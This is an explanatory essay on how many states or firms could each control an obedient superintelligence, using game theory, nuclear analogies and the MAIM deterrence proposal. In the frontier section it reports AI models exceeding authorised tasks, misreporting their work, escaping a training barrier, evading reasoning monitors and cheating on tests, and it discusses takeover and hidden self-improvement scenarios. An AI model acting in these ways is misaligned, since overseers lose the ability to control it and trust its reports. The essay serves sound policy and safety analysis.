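# How many states or groups could each control an obedient superintelligence without catastrophe, and what would keep the number small

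## Obedient superintelligences and their controllers

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Much of the research on its dangers is about whether its builders could make it do what they want. If they could, another question would be how many states, firms or alliances could each own an obedient superintelligence without catastrophe, and what would stop others from acquiring one. No superintelligence exists yet to observe, so researchers rely on arguments, formal models, the record of nuclear weapons and measurements of present AI systems. What obedience means and how to count the owners are open to argument. There is a record of how well today's systems obey, but it is short and comes largely from the firms that build them.

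Suppose three governments each own an obedient superintelligence, and each orders its system to keep the country safe from attack. Each system looks for the surest way to do this and reports that the other two superintelligences are the gravest threat, that they are improving every month, and that a strike on their data centres would be more likely to work today than next year. None of the systems has malfunctioned, but each government now has to decide whether to order a strike, knowing that the other two have probably had the same advice.

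### What obedience means

The usual definition comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) that an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he used the more specific name "intent alignment" for this property, and an AI that has it is now commonly called "intent-aligned."

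The definition covers an AI's motives but not its knowledge or skill. Christiano gives the example of an assistant who believes H likes apples and goes to buy some, when H prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because it is trying to do what H wants. An aligned AI can also overlook a side effect, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano also excluded the question of which aims are right, so an AI that faithfully serves a warlord is as intent-aligned as one that faithfully serves a hospital.

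In the AXRP interview, Christiano first describes an AI that is trying to do what "you" want, and a few sentences later one that is trying to do what "we" want. The difference matters little if the AI has a single owner who means well. It matters a great deal if three governments each control an AI, because each system does what its own government wants, and the governments need not want the same thing.

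A value-aligned system, by contrast, acts on good values of its own or on humanity's, so it can refuse its owner. The philosopher Iason Gabriel lists six things an AI might follow: a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, and values, meaning what the AI morally ought to do. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* (2022), a forum post that reproduces the list, points out that all but the last describe a relation between a human and that human's AI. An AI that served a government's interests rather than its literal instructions might talk it out of a foolish war, but would have no reason to oppose a profitable one.

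Christiano conceded that "what H wants" is even harder to make precise than "trying". The difficulty grows when H is a state, because its ministers, generals and voters want different things. So "controller" here means the person, firm, state or bloc whose orders a superintelligence ultimately obeys.

A multipolar world has several powers, none of them able to dominate the rest. *Multipolar Scenarios*, by Raemon and Dakara, defines the corresponding scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. The opposite is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. According to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), such an agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain. The concept is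 deliberately abstract, so a democratic world government, a tyranny or one dominant AI would all qualify.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable, and those successors do the same. If this happens quickly enough, a developer with a lead of a few months might gain one that nobody else can close, turning a multipolar world into a singleton. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said that models still needed people to step in and to understand the work when they built the next generation, but that this might change soon (Global News, *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, 2026). The same article reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

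### Why obedience leaves the conflict in place

The 2022 post on intent alignment argues against stopping at obedience more directly than most. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI roughly as capable as skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, which several authors expect to become superintelligent soon afterwards. The post argues that existential risk (the "x-risk" of its title), the risk of extinction or equally permanent ruin, would be far higher with intent-aligned AGI than with AGI aligned to a society's shared values. It also argues that solving intent alignment first could even leave the world worse off than not solving it.

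The argument starts from the fact that there will be many humans and many AGIs. People want conflicting things from one another and for the world, so AGIs that serve them faithfully will pursue conflicting ends, far too quickly for any existing human procedure to resolve the disputes. One of the AGIs could not act as judge, because the people it does not belong to would have no reason to accept its ruling. They would have to endorse the process, and on the post's account only democratic procedures secure that endorsement. The conflicts are therefore likely to spiral, and the AGIs involved would be powerful enough for the outcome to be existential.

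If intent-aligned AGI is invented before techniques for making AI answer to society as a whole, its owners would suddenly have much more power than everyone else, and their advantage would probably compound. They would then have a motive to hold back any such technique, since adopting it would mean giving up that power.

The opening premises are hard to dispute, but the conclusion depends more on the later steps, which have less support. A controller who fears escalation can order its system to wait for a human decision, although this puts the controller at some disadvantage if a rival does not wait. The claim that only democratic procedures can settle such conflicts is too strong, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits on their nuclear arsenals without a shared parliament or even a roughly shared idea of justice. The post estimates neither of the probabilities it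 compares, so its claim that one is "far higher" is only as strong as the reasoning behind it.

One commenter replied that an intent-aligned AGI in the hands of a thoughtful and altruistic team could speed up the team's moral reflection. The team would quickly reach conclusions that would otherwise have taken it a very long time, and the AGI could then work towards putting them into practice. On this view, obedience to good people is enough. The reply is reasonable for a single well-meaning owner. But the commenter granted that the worry could be especially important in a case with several controllers, where a full solution to intent alignment becomes easy for corporations and bad actors to use and AI advances slowly enough for them to build powerful AGIs of their own.

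Another commenter argued that strong enough intent alignment already includes social alignment, because every human intention carries unspoken conditions. Someone who asks an AI to clone a strawberry, for example, also wants to stay healthy and wants traffic to keep moving. The post's author replied that many people intend to disrupt the social order or harm others. That reply seems right for states, since a general who orders the destruction of an enemy's air defences has no unspoken wish to spare the enemy harm.

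A third reply proposed distributing AI widely, so that no small group could gather all the power. The post's author expected something between AGI for everyone and AGI in the hands of one benevolent group. Disagreement is sharpest about this middle range, with a handful of owners or a few dozen. The AI safety writer Seth Herd has argued that with that many owners, somebody would eventually strike first.

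### Counting controllers

A workable way to count controllers is to imagine that everyone with some influence over a superintelligence gives it contradictory orders at the same moment, and to treat whoever it obeys as its controller.

A government that runs a thousand copies of a superintelligence counts as one controller, however many data centres they fill. The copies may differ over methods, but the same office settles their differences. The government remains one controller only as long as its chain of command holds. If the army's copies obey the chief of staff and the interior ministry's copies obey the president, there are two controllers, though foreign observers might count only one until a coup revealed the split.

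A firm under a state's orders is harder to classify, because states interfere with firms in different ways. According to *The AI Model the Government Pulled 3 Days After Launch* (Pritchard, 2026), the US government pulled Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 three days after its release in June 2026. The article appeared on a small technology site and treats some of the surrounding claims as contested, so it serves better as an illustration than as evidence. A government that can take a model off the market has a veto, but it may not be able to direct the model to do something over the firm's objection. If it can, the state is the controller and the firm is its contractor. Otherwise the firm is the controller, subject to the state's veto.

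A country with one developer has one controller, whether that is the firm or a government that can command it. Four developers in one country count as four controllers if they answer to nobody, but as one if the government can command them all. An emergency law could reduce the count from four to one overnight without changing the number of machines.

If five allied states build one system and agree that it will act only when all five consent, the bloc is one controller, because any member can block an order but none can get one obeyed on its own. Whether the bloc remains one controller depends largely on where it keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute, meaning the chips and computing work that AI needs, can run the model. If each ally holds a full copy in its own data centre and only a promise keeps it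 from running that copy alone, a serious quarrel could turn one controller into five. If the weights are kept in a single place that no member can seize, a member that breaks its promise still can't run the model alone.

Customers who rent a system are users, and some can have more freedom than others without becoming controllers. Anthropic's two top models of November 2026 are an example. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic restricts it to organisations that pass its verification programmes and to some business customers. A verified customer can ask for things that an ordinary one cannot, but Anthropic still keeps the weights and decides who has access.

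Installing a model on the customer's own premises makes it harder to tell users from controllers. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a news digest, reported in early December that AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, had begun to offer Claude this way. If the seller can still refuse requests and withdraw the service, and the customer cannot read the weights, the customer remains a user. A customer who could remove the restrictions and keep the system running against the seller's wishes would be a controller, whatever the contract said.

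A thief who copies a superintelligence's weights and has the compute to run them can become another controller, and the original owner may not notice the theft. If training had tied the system's obedience to its first owner, the copy would at first refuse to cooperate with the thief. But whoever has the weights can alter them, and retraining a stolen model to obey someone new would presumably cost much less than building one from nothing. Whether a superintelligence could resist retraining is an open question. Publishing the weights could also add controllers, but with the owner's consent. Amazon released its first open-weight model, Ergo, at the start of December 2026, according to the same digest; anyone may download, run and alter the weights of such a model. If a developer released a superintelligence this way, every party with enough compute could become a controller, and only the cost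 of the hardware would limit the number.

The number of controllers is a poor guide to how many people use a superintelligence or how many have a say in what its controller does, though people often confuse these numbers. An alliance of thirty democracies that jointly owned one superintelligence and rented restricted access to the public would be one controller, with perhaps billions of users and hundreds of millions of voters who had some say over what the alliance did. Three dictators who kept their systems to themselves would be three controllers, with few users and three people who had a say.

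The risk of war between owners depends mainly on the controllers. The risk that a customer gets help with a biological weapon depends on the users and on how well the restrictions hold. Whether the arrangement is tyrannical depends on how many people have a say. A policy can move the numbers of controllers, users and people with a say in opposite directions. Merging two national projects removes a controller and may give more people a say, while publishing a model's weights greatly increases the number of both controllers and users.

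### What a stable equilibrium has to survive

A stable equilibrium is a situation that no controller gains by leaving and that survives shocks, errors and new technology. In debates about AI, the phrase often also implies a third requirement, that the situation should be decent to live in. An arrangement can meet any one of these requirements and fail the other two.

In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Peace among the three governments is an equilibrium if none of them expects to gain by attacking. Even a mistaken expectation matters, because a government that wrongly believes its strike would succeed has the same reason to launch it as one that is right. Permanent conflict is also an equilibrium if each side would do worse by disarming first.

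Even if no controller has a reason to attack, peace can break down by accident. A sensor might give a false alarm, a leader might die and be replaced by a reckless successor, or a system might find a weapon that makes the old defences useless. Small yearly risks add up. An arrangement with a one in a hundred chance of collapsing each year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, and one with a one in a thousand chance has about a 90 per cent chance. These rates are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real one. New weapons are a particular concern because superintelligences would be inventing them. A balance that suits this year's weapons might have to hold next year against weapons nobody had foreseen, and recursive self-improvement could shorten that interval.

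A lasting peace among controllers might still be a catastrophe for the people living under it, and people who agree on every fact about such a world may disagree about whether to call it stable or catastrophic. Three totalitarian states, for example, might deter one another perfectly for a thousand years. Their security against attack would also prevent outsiders from helping each regime's victims, and obedient machines could replace the soldiers and officials who might one day refuse an order. Countries without a superintelligence might find the same peace intolerable for a different reason, because they would live on terms that the controllers set.

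### The frontier in late 2026

Today's AI systems are not superintelligences, but their developers are the most likely first controllers of one. In November 2026 the three large American developers all released new flagship models within ten days. According to TecAdmin's list, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, Google released three Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), adds Meta as a fourth American competitor and counts 44 models from the four firms over the year.

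No firm has a clear lead. Anthropic reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 on one benchmark, by 53.9 to 51.4 per cent, and that Fable 5.2 scored well above Anthropic's earlier models on others. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat the strongest Fable model on a test of multistep professional work. All these results come from the vendors. Still, if superintelligence grew out of the present field without a sudden jump by one developer, several firms would probably build it. These five firms would then be five controllers, or two if Washington and Beijing could command them. The November models are all closed-weight, so their makers have not yet passed control to the public.

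Obedience is not guaranteed. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had gone beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and had sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been trying to stop its models from giving up when a task became difficult, and had to weigh that persistence against the danger of unauthorised action. A model that gives up less easily may also be less ready to stop and ask for permission.

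On 20 September, a different OpenAI model got around the barrier meant to keep it offline during training and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, Mint reports, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's November statement. OpenAI says it has since built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

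GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the shelved model on 17 November, and the evidence on whether it obeys better is mixed. OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), found both new models similar to the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It is the first publicly released OpenAI model to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

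Anthropic has begun to slow itself down. In November it postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and said that it would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build successors. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, Global News reports.

These failures don't show that obedience is impossible, and developers found them because they were looking for them. Some developers' systems may also fail more often than others'. AI Forecast Ledger notes that in independent tests in December, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated far less than those of rival developers. If a difference like that persisted, some of the first owners of a superintelligence would have systems that obeyed them, while others would mistakenly believe that theirs did.

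## The argument that someone would attack first

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a forum post from August 2024, Seth Herd argues that catastrophe would be frighteningly likely even if every owner's system obeyed. He asked readers to convince him that he was wrong, and revised the post as they tried. Neither the post nor the discussion below it offers data, so the dispute rests mostly on argument. The relevant formal models are simple enough to work through by hand.

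### From obedience to a first strike

Herd expects the first AGIs to take orders from particular people, because the people who run AI projects like power and, almost by definition, prefer their own values to an average of everyone's. He also thinks that obedience is easier to build than good values, and that it leaves room to correct mistakes while progress is gradual. He writes that even if this technical argument is weak, it will give the people in charge an excuse to do what they already wanted.

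One reader suggested solving the problem by ordering an obedient system to do the right thing. Herd replied that the owner would have to specify right for whom. He added that with several superintelligences, even a well-meaning one would have to guess at the others' plans and weapons. The second point seems more serious to me, because a kind owner knows as little about rivals as a selfish one.

Whoever gets an AGI first could try to stop anyone else from building one. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls such a move a "pivotal act". His usual example, quoted in Eli Tyre's *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, is to burn all the GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Yudkowsky wanted to prevent others from building an AI that nobody controlled. If superintelligences were obedient, the purpose would be to prevent any rival superintelligence, controlled or not.

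Herd doubts that the first AGI could stop rival projects if progress is fairly gradual. It would have to sabotage existing projects by hacking their software, then watch the whole world for new ones. The attempt might fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the owners might lack the nerve to try. He is less sure that a government would hold back, since governments take risks and he thinks it naive to expect them to pass up world-changing power.

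If nobody performs a pivotal act, the number of AGIs that can improve themselves without human help grows, and so does the number of owners. Herd asks how long it would be before somebody tells an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. Hidden from rivals, it would build factories that build more factories, use them to become more intelligent, and keep inventing weapons until it had one that would win with losses its owner could accept. This growth compounds, so whoever starts first probably wins.

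During the discussion, Herd came to think that the biggest problem was who would attack first. People with selfish aims hesitate less than decent people to risk mass destruction, so the worst of the controllers tends to attack first. If he is right, having mostly well-meaning controllers would not help much.

He found none of his readers' suggestions workable. He concluded that humanity could probably survive a handful of superintelligences under a few different governments, but not indefinitely, unless the systems devised a way to coordinate that no human has yet thought of. He hoped the first owners would declare and enforce a moratorium.

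In a later edit he also changed his forecast from many owners and an eventual war to a few owners who try early to keep their number small. He now thought the danger so obvious that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before self-improving systems spread, even at great risk. In a draft comment on US policy in *Seth Herd's Shortform*, Herd reasons that the American government will recognise what AGI means for national security and, if it does so soon enough, might work with China to slow the spread.

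### When waiting would be fatal

Tyre asks when a conflict between powerful AI systems would make it necessary to strike first. He wrote mainly about systems outside human control, but his conditions concern weapons, so they also apply to systems that obey. He assumes that several developers stay close in capability. For a first strike to be necessary, the conflict must then depend on a technology that either favours the attacker or favours the more intelligent side over the side with more resources. It must also be possible to develop and use that technology cheaply or secretly.

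A technology or a period is offence-dominant if attacking costs less than defending or is more likely to succeed. The idea comes from international relations and military strategy, where analysts use it to judge how likely a conflict is, according to *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If defence is easier, a government that fears attack can spend on defences instead of attacking its rivals.

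To explain the balance between intelligence and resources, Tyre imagines two AIs, scoring 100 and 150 on some scale of intelligence, that fight each other with fleets of drones, and asks how many extra drones the less intelligent one would need to match the other. If a modest number is enough, resources decide the war, and a government with a slightly inferior system but more factories is fairly safe. If no realistic number is enough, a small lead in intelligence decides the war, and every upgrade to a rival's system is a military threat.

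The condition about cost explains why nuclear weapons have not already produced the outcome Herd warns of. There is little defence against a nuclear launch except the threat of retaliation. But the weapons need scarce uranium and a long, conspicuous development programme, so other countries have been able to hold the number of nuclear powers to about nine. Tyre writes that if anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with household materials, the world would have little hope of preventing the weapons' spread or use.

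Tyre thinks that all his conditions will probably hold, because of what he calls adverse selection. The attacker chooses the avenue of attack, and the defender has to defend there. Defence might be easier in cyberwar, in the air and at sea, but if attack wins on a single front, the attacker will use that front, and the conflict as a whole will favour offence. Likewise, if a more intelligent side has the advantage in only one domain, it can begin there and convert its gains into resources for the others. If no front favours attack today, the next generation of AI may open one within months.

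In a footnote, Tyre reports a reader's objection that history contains few weapons of this kind. Russia could choose among many ways of attacking Ukraine and still failed to crush it. German submarines did heavy damage to Allied shipping in the Atlantic during the First World War, but dominating one theatre did not win Germany the war. Tyre is unsure what to make of this. He suggests that aggressors usually want to take what their victims have, so they seldom fight to annihilate them. He also suspects that lopsided conflicts end quickly or never start, so the wars people remember are the evenly matched ones.

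The submarine example shows that the adverse selection argument holds only if winning on the weakest front also wins the war. An attacker who cripples a rival's data centres still has to deal with the rival's missiles, hidden copies of the model and allies. The victim can also choose where to hit back, so the attacker has to worry about its own weakest point. Tyre's argument therefore works for a weapon that disarms a rival completely and at once, but is much weaker for anything less. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could invent such a weapon.

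### If a first strike wins, so does a pivotal act

One commenter found a contradiction between Herd's claims that striking first wins and that pivotal acts are too hard. For its victory to last, the first attacker must be able to stop anyone from building a new rival that would displace it, and an attack that does this is a pivotal act.

Herd accepted that the two need the same capabilities, but replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult, bloody and dangerous. Owners reluctant to cause bloodshed may delay until only bloodier options are left, and the worst owner may act in the meantime. The argument then depends less on what the machines can do and more on what their owners are willing to order.

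I think the reply saves the argument but weakens it. Part of the contradiction disappears if we allow for time, because an early AGI may be too weak to stop its rivals while a later one may be strong enough. But when a winning strike first becomes possible, only the owners of the most advanced systems can launch one. The worst owner can strike only if every owner ahead of them holds back long enough for them to reach the same capability. That is easy to believe if the leaders are a few weeks ahead, but harder if they are two years ahead.

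Another commenter pointed out that the United States did not stop the Soviet Union from building an atomic bomb, although doing so might have preserved a world with one nuclear power. The commenter expected similar reluctance over AI, because sabotage on this scale is illegal, no developer appears to be planning it, and a government would be unsure how far a rival had got. This precedent supports Herd's claim about nerve, but it is only one case, and American leaders had no superintelligence they could use to track the Soviet project or work out how to stop it without a war.

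The difficulty also depends on how much a pivotal act has to achieve. Another commenter noted that people use the term both for taking permanent control of the world and for preventing anyone else from taking control in the foreseeable future. The second aim might be much easier, and a government could pursue it in the name of self-defence.

### Whether an attacker could hide and outgrow its rivals

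Much of the disagreement was about how much of an advantage attackers would have. One sceptic thought that only biotechnology came close to favouring the attacker as strongly as Herd assumed. In other areas, the sceptic argued, defenders would have their own AGIs and far more resources than a rogue owner. Herd answered that a hidden attacker could grow exponentially. The sceptic replied that the defenders could too, which would leave the balance between the two sides unchanged.

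Some invented figures illustrate their disagreement. Suppose that an automized industry doubles every month. An attacker who starts six months before its rivals gains a factor of 64, and if everyone then grows at the same rate, the rivals never catch up. But a large state might start with 64 times the industry that a secret project could divert unnoticed, which would cancel the head start. Herd's scenario therefore works only if the attacker starts with a sizeable share of the world's resources or the defenders are slow to notice and respond. He expects them to be slow, because decent owners would be reluctant to use the Moon, let alone the Earth, for military production.

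Herd also thinks that physics favours the attacker, since it is easier to release a great deal of energy at a target than to build one that can withstand it. This is true of a building or a city, but less clearly true of a government that can spread its data centres and weapons over many places and hide some of them. He granted that the dynamics were more complex and that the answer was unknown.

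Another commenter argued against the idea that an early AGI could improve itself in secret. It might do AI research and help plan the training of its successor, but training would still need a large cluster of commercial chips, or manufacturing precise enough to make them, and either would be hard to conceal. The commenter also doubted that it could directly rewrite its own mind, because the best neurosurgeons in the world could not make a patient more intelligent even with tools that let them edit single neurons. This commenter expected at least two or three years in which AI was about as capable as people but could not fully improve itself.

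Herd agreed that he meant improvement with no humans involved, which would have to wait for commercial robots roughly as capable as human workers. He expected those within ten years, and worried that the delay would make people complacent about letting AGI spread. A third participant suggested that a fast enough AI might do decades of theoretical research in months and find ways to learn without a separate training run. The late-2026 evidence does not settle this, since Anthropic's models speed up AI research but still need people to step in.

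Little had been written about offence and defence by 2024, when one commenter had only an old forum post and a Twitter poll with 30 votes to go by. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) concluded that the balance varies by domain and is uncertain overall. Several imperfect defences might together be good enough, unless winning in one domain is enough for a takeover, in which case the attacker needs only to find that domain. This is close to Tyre's point about adverse selection, and like Tyre, they have no measurements to test it.

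They add that defenders must obey laws that attackers can ignore. An AI security company could do little outside its clients' systems, and an AI police force could act only on its own territory and only after somebody had broken the law. This would matter a great deal if the attacker were a private owner and the defender a company. It would matter less between states, because an army can act abroad, though other countries may treat its actions as acts of war.

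The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* goes further and calls the belief in any such balance the most important misconception in the debate. If that is right, it is a mistake to ask whether AI favours offence in general. This criticism would not affect Tyre's argument, which requires only one weapon that wins outright.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Herd describes the contest as a prisoner's dilemma with many players and no second round. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all of them do better if none defects than if all do. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, includes one in which a defence minister negotiates limits on autonomous weapons with a rival state. Both countries would be better off under a strict limit than in an arms race, but each would do best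 by speeding ahead while the other keeps to the limit, so both are tempted to cheat.

In a stag hunt, by contrast, a hunter who defects against a cooperating partner does worse than by cooperating. Two hunters can catch a stag if both wait for it, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers a share of the stag to a hare, but a hunter who waits while the other chases a hare gets nothing. The game therefore has two equilibria, with both hunters waiting or both chasing hares. As *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) explains, the hare is the less risky choice for hunters who don't trust each other.

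*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, applies the distinction to nuclear weapons. Building them can be a prisoner's dilemma, since a country gains by being the only one that has them. Using them is a stag hunt if each side could still strike back after being hit, but less effectively. In the post's example, each country gets 0 if both stay peaceful. If one strikes, it gets −2 because the other hits back, and the country it struck gets −5. If both strike, each gets −4. Neither has any reason to start a war, but each would want to strike if it expected the other to.

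Several authors have argued that the race to build superintelligence is also a stag hunt, which they often call a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, argues that the race is so dangerous that a state does best to hold back if it can trust its rival to do the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) traces this view to fears of war between great powers and of losing control over the AI. In its own model, the costs of racing can exceed the benefits of winning.

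But if obedience is solved, the fear of losing control goes away, which removes much of the case for treating the race as a stag hunt. In the 2026 forum post's model, the outcome depends on the chance that the winner's AI escapes control, and on how bad that would be compared with how good it would be to win. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a stag hunt when the chance is above 10 per cent and a prisoner's dilemma when it is below. Reliable obedience pushes that chance towards zero, so governments that fully trusted their engineers would have more reason to race than governments that did not.

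Attacking a rival that already has a superintelligence is a separate decision, because the attack can fail even if the attacker's system obeys perfectly. One commenter objected that the real world has no one-shot games, since states meet again and others can punish an aggressor. Herd agreed that the prisoner's dilemma was an imperfect fit but thought it frighteningly close, because an owner who struck first with a superintelligence could be reasonably sure of surviving and prospering, and would no longer need anyone's cooperation. The game would then end after one round, but an attack that only damaged the rival would leave further rounds to play.

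### When an attack would pay

Suppose a government values victory at 100, peace at 90 and defeat at 0, and that a failed attack means defeat. If the government is certain that its rival will never attack, waiting is worth 90. Attacking is worth 100 multiplied by the chance of winning, so it is the better choice only if that chance is above 90 per cent.

Now suppose that the government thinks its rival is 30 per cent likely to strike, and that being struck means defeat. Waiting leads to peace only 70 per cent of the time, so it is worth 0.7 × 90 = 63. An attack now pays if its chance of winning is above 63 per cent. More generally, if p is the chance that an attack succeeds and q is the chance that the rival strikes first, attacking pays when

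100p > 90(1 − q).

Under this formula, the two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma if p is above 90 per cent, because attacking is then better whatever the rival intends. If p is lower, they are in a stag hunt, and peace is best as long as each trusts the other enough. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result for a human authority deciding whether to shut down an AGI. Trust can last only if the AGI would not gain by fighting an authority that trusted it.

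Waiting can require a lot of trust. With a 70 per cent chance of winning, attacking is worth 70, and waiting is worth more only if the government puts its chance of being struck below about 22 per cent. A government with no idea what its rival intended would assume even odds and value waiting at 45, so it would attack even though it preferred peace to anything it could expect from war.

Each side's fear can also increase the other's. Suppose that two governments each believe that striking first would give them a 70 per cent chance of victory. The first learns that the second sees a 30 per cent risk of being attacked. That risk gives the second good reason to strike, and the first can work this out. The first therefore expects an attack and launches its own, although neither government wanted a war or had done anything hostile.

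The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that being struck means certain defeat. If the rival's strike is as likely to fail as the government's own, and a failed strike hands victory to the defender, the threshold at 30 per cent suspicion rises from 63 to about 72 per cent. Making peace more attractive also helps a little. A commenter pointed Herd to a scheme for sharing the gains from AI, and he agreed that it would reduce the urge to strike first, but in the original example raising the value of peace from 90 to 98 only moves the threshold from 63 to 69 per cent. Cutting the suspected chance of attack from 30 to 10 per cent instead moves it to 81 per cent.

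A failed attack might also be much worse than an ordinary defeat. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case, in which the prize of a first strike must be worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it does not, and I is a fixed cost that the attacker pays either way. With a cost of 10, damage of 100 and an even chance of success, the prize must be worth more than 120. If the damage doubles, the figure rises to 220. If the chance of success falls to 10 per cent instead, it rises to 1,000. The paper contrasts this with the race to deploy AGI, where it finds no credible threat of retaliation, so that the size of the possible disaster has no effect on the decision. Its race is about deployment under a shared risk of catastrophe. Between obedient superintelligences, the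 nuclear formula would apply if a victim could still hit back.

### What the superintelligences would advise

Each government would presumably ask its superintelligence before starting a war, and one of Herd's commenters drew some hope from this. If treating the contest as winner-take-all would obviously lead to disaster, and cooperation would be better for the typical participant, each controller's system would say so, at least until the controller ordered it to stop. Herd welcomed the idea but was not sure that cooperation would be better.

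His doubt is reasonable, because an intent-aligned adviser serves one government, not the typical participant. In a prisoner's dilemma, its honest advice would be to attack. Better advice helps most in a stag hunt, where wars can begin by mistake. A superintelligence might correct a general's inflated estimate of the chance of victory, or find a way for two governments to show each other that neither was preparing to strike. But the rival could use its own superintelligence to hide its preparations. On the figures above, even a faithful adviser would recommend war if it saw a 70 per cent chance of victory and a one in four chance that the rival was about to strike.

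## What could keep a few controllers at peace

Rival governments could avoid a war over superintelligence in two ways. They could stop one another from building it, or several could build it and each find that attacking the others was not worth the risk. Writers often conflate the two, but a threat that works in the first case may be useless in the second. A government can threaten to wreck the data centre where a rival is training its first superintelligence, but that threat achieves much less once copies of the finished system are running in many places. The evidence in both cases consists of arguments, mostly by analogy with nuclear weapons.

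### Sabotage before anyone has a superintelligence

The best-known plan of the first kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper compares it to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after being attacked. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

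Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that a state with the only superhuman AI scientists could invent weapons faster than anyone else could answer them, and might even overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Russia, for example, would not believe an American promise to use such a system only for peaceful purposes. They expect that rivals would therefore want to stop the project before it was too late, and probably could, because a leading AI project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most developers also have lax security, and powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

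Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without humans. This is the extreme form of recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic had not reached it by November 2026. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, warns that a recursion could turn a small lead into an unbeatable one, and that the state attempting it might lose control of the result. If engineers had already worked out how to make AI obedient, only the first danger would remain. A state's allies would then have less reason to object, because they have less to fear from its dominance than its enemies do.

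Sabotage would start small. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that goes from espionage to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a more detailed list for a case in which China wants to stop a US superintelligence project. After cyberattacks, China might covertly hire American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, or assassinate leading AI researchers. The next steps are conventional missiles, then tactical nuclear weapons, and finally a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across much of the country. Delaney thinks China is far less likely to use the measures near the top. The lower steps serve partly to warn the target how seriously its rival takes the project, while leaving time to negotiate.

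This is stable only if governments know the escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a general war. Data centres must also stay vulnerable, and a state that buried or heavily defended them would alarm its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to keep discussing where their red lines are and to move from spying on one another to agreed inspections. Delaney adds that a government that favoured MAIM should build its data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity. But security weak enough for a rival to sabotage a model may also be weak enough for a thief to copy it.

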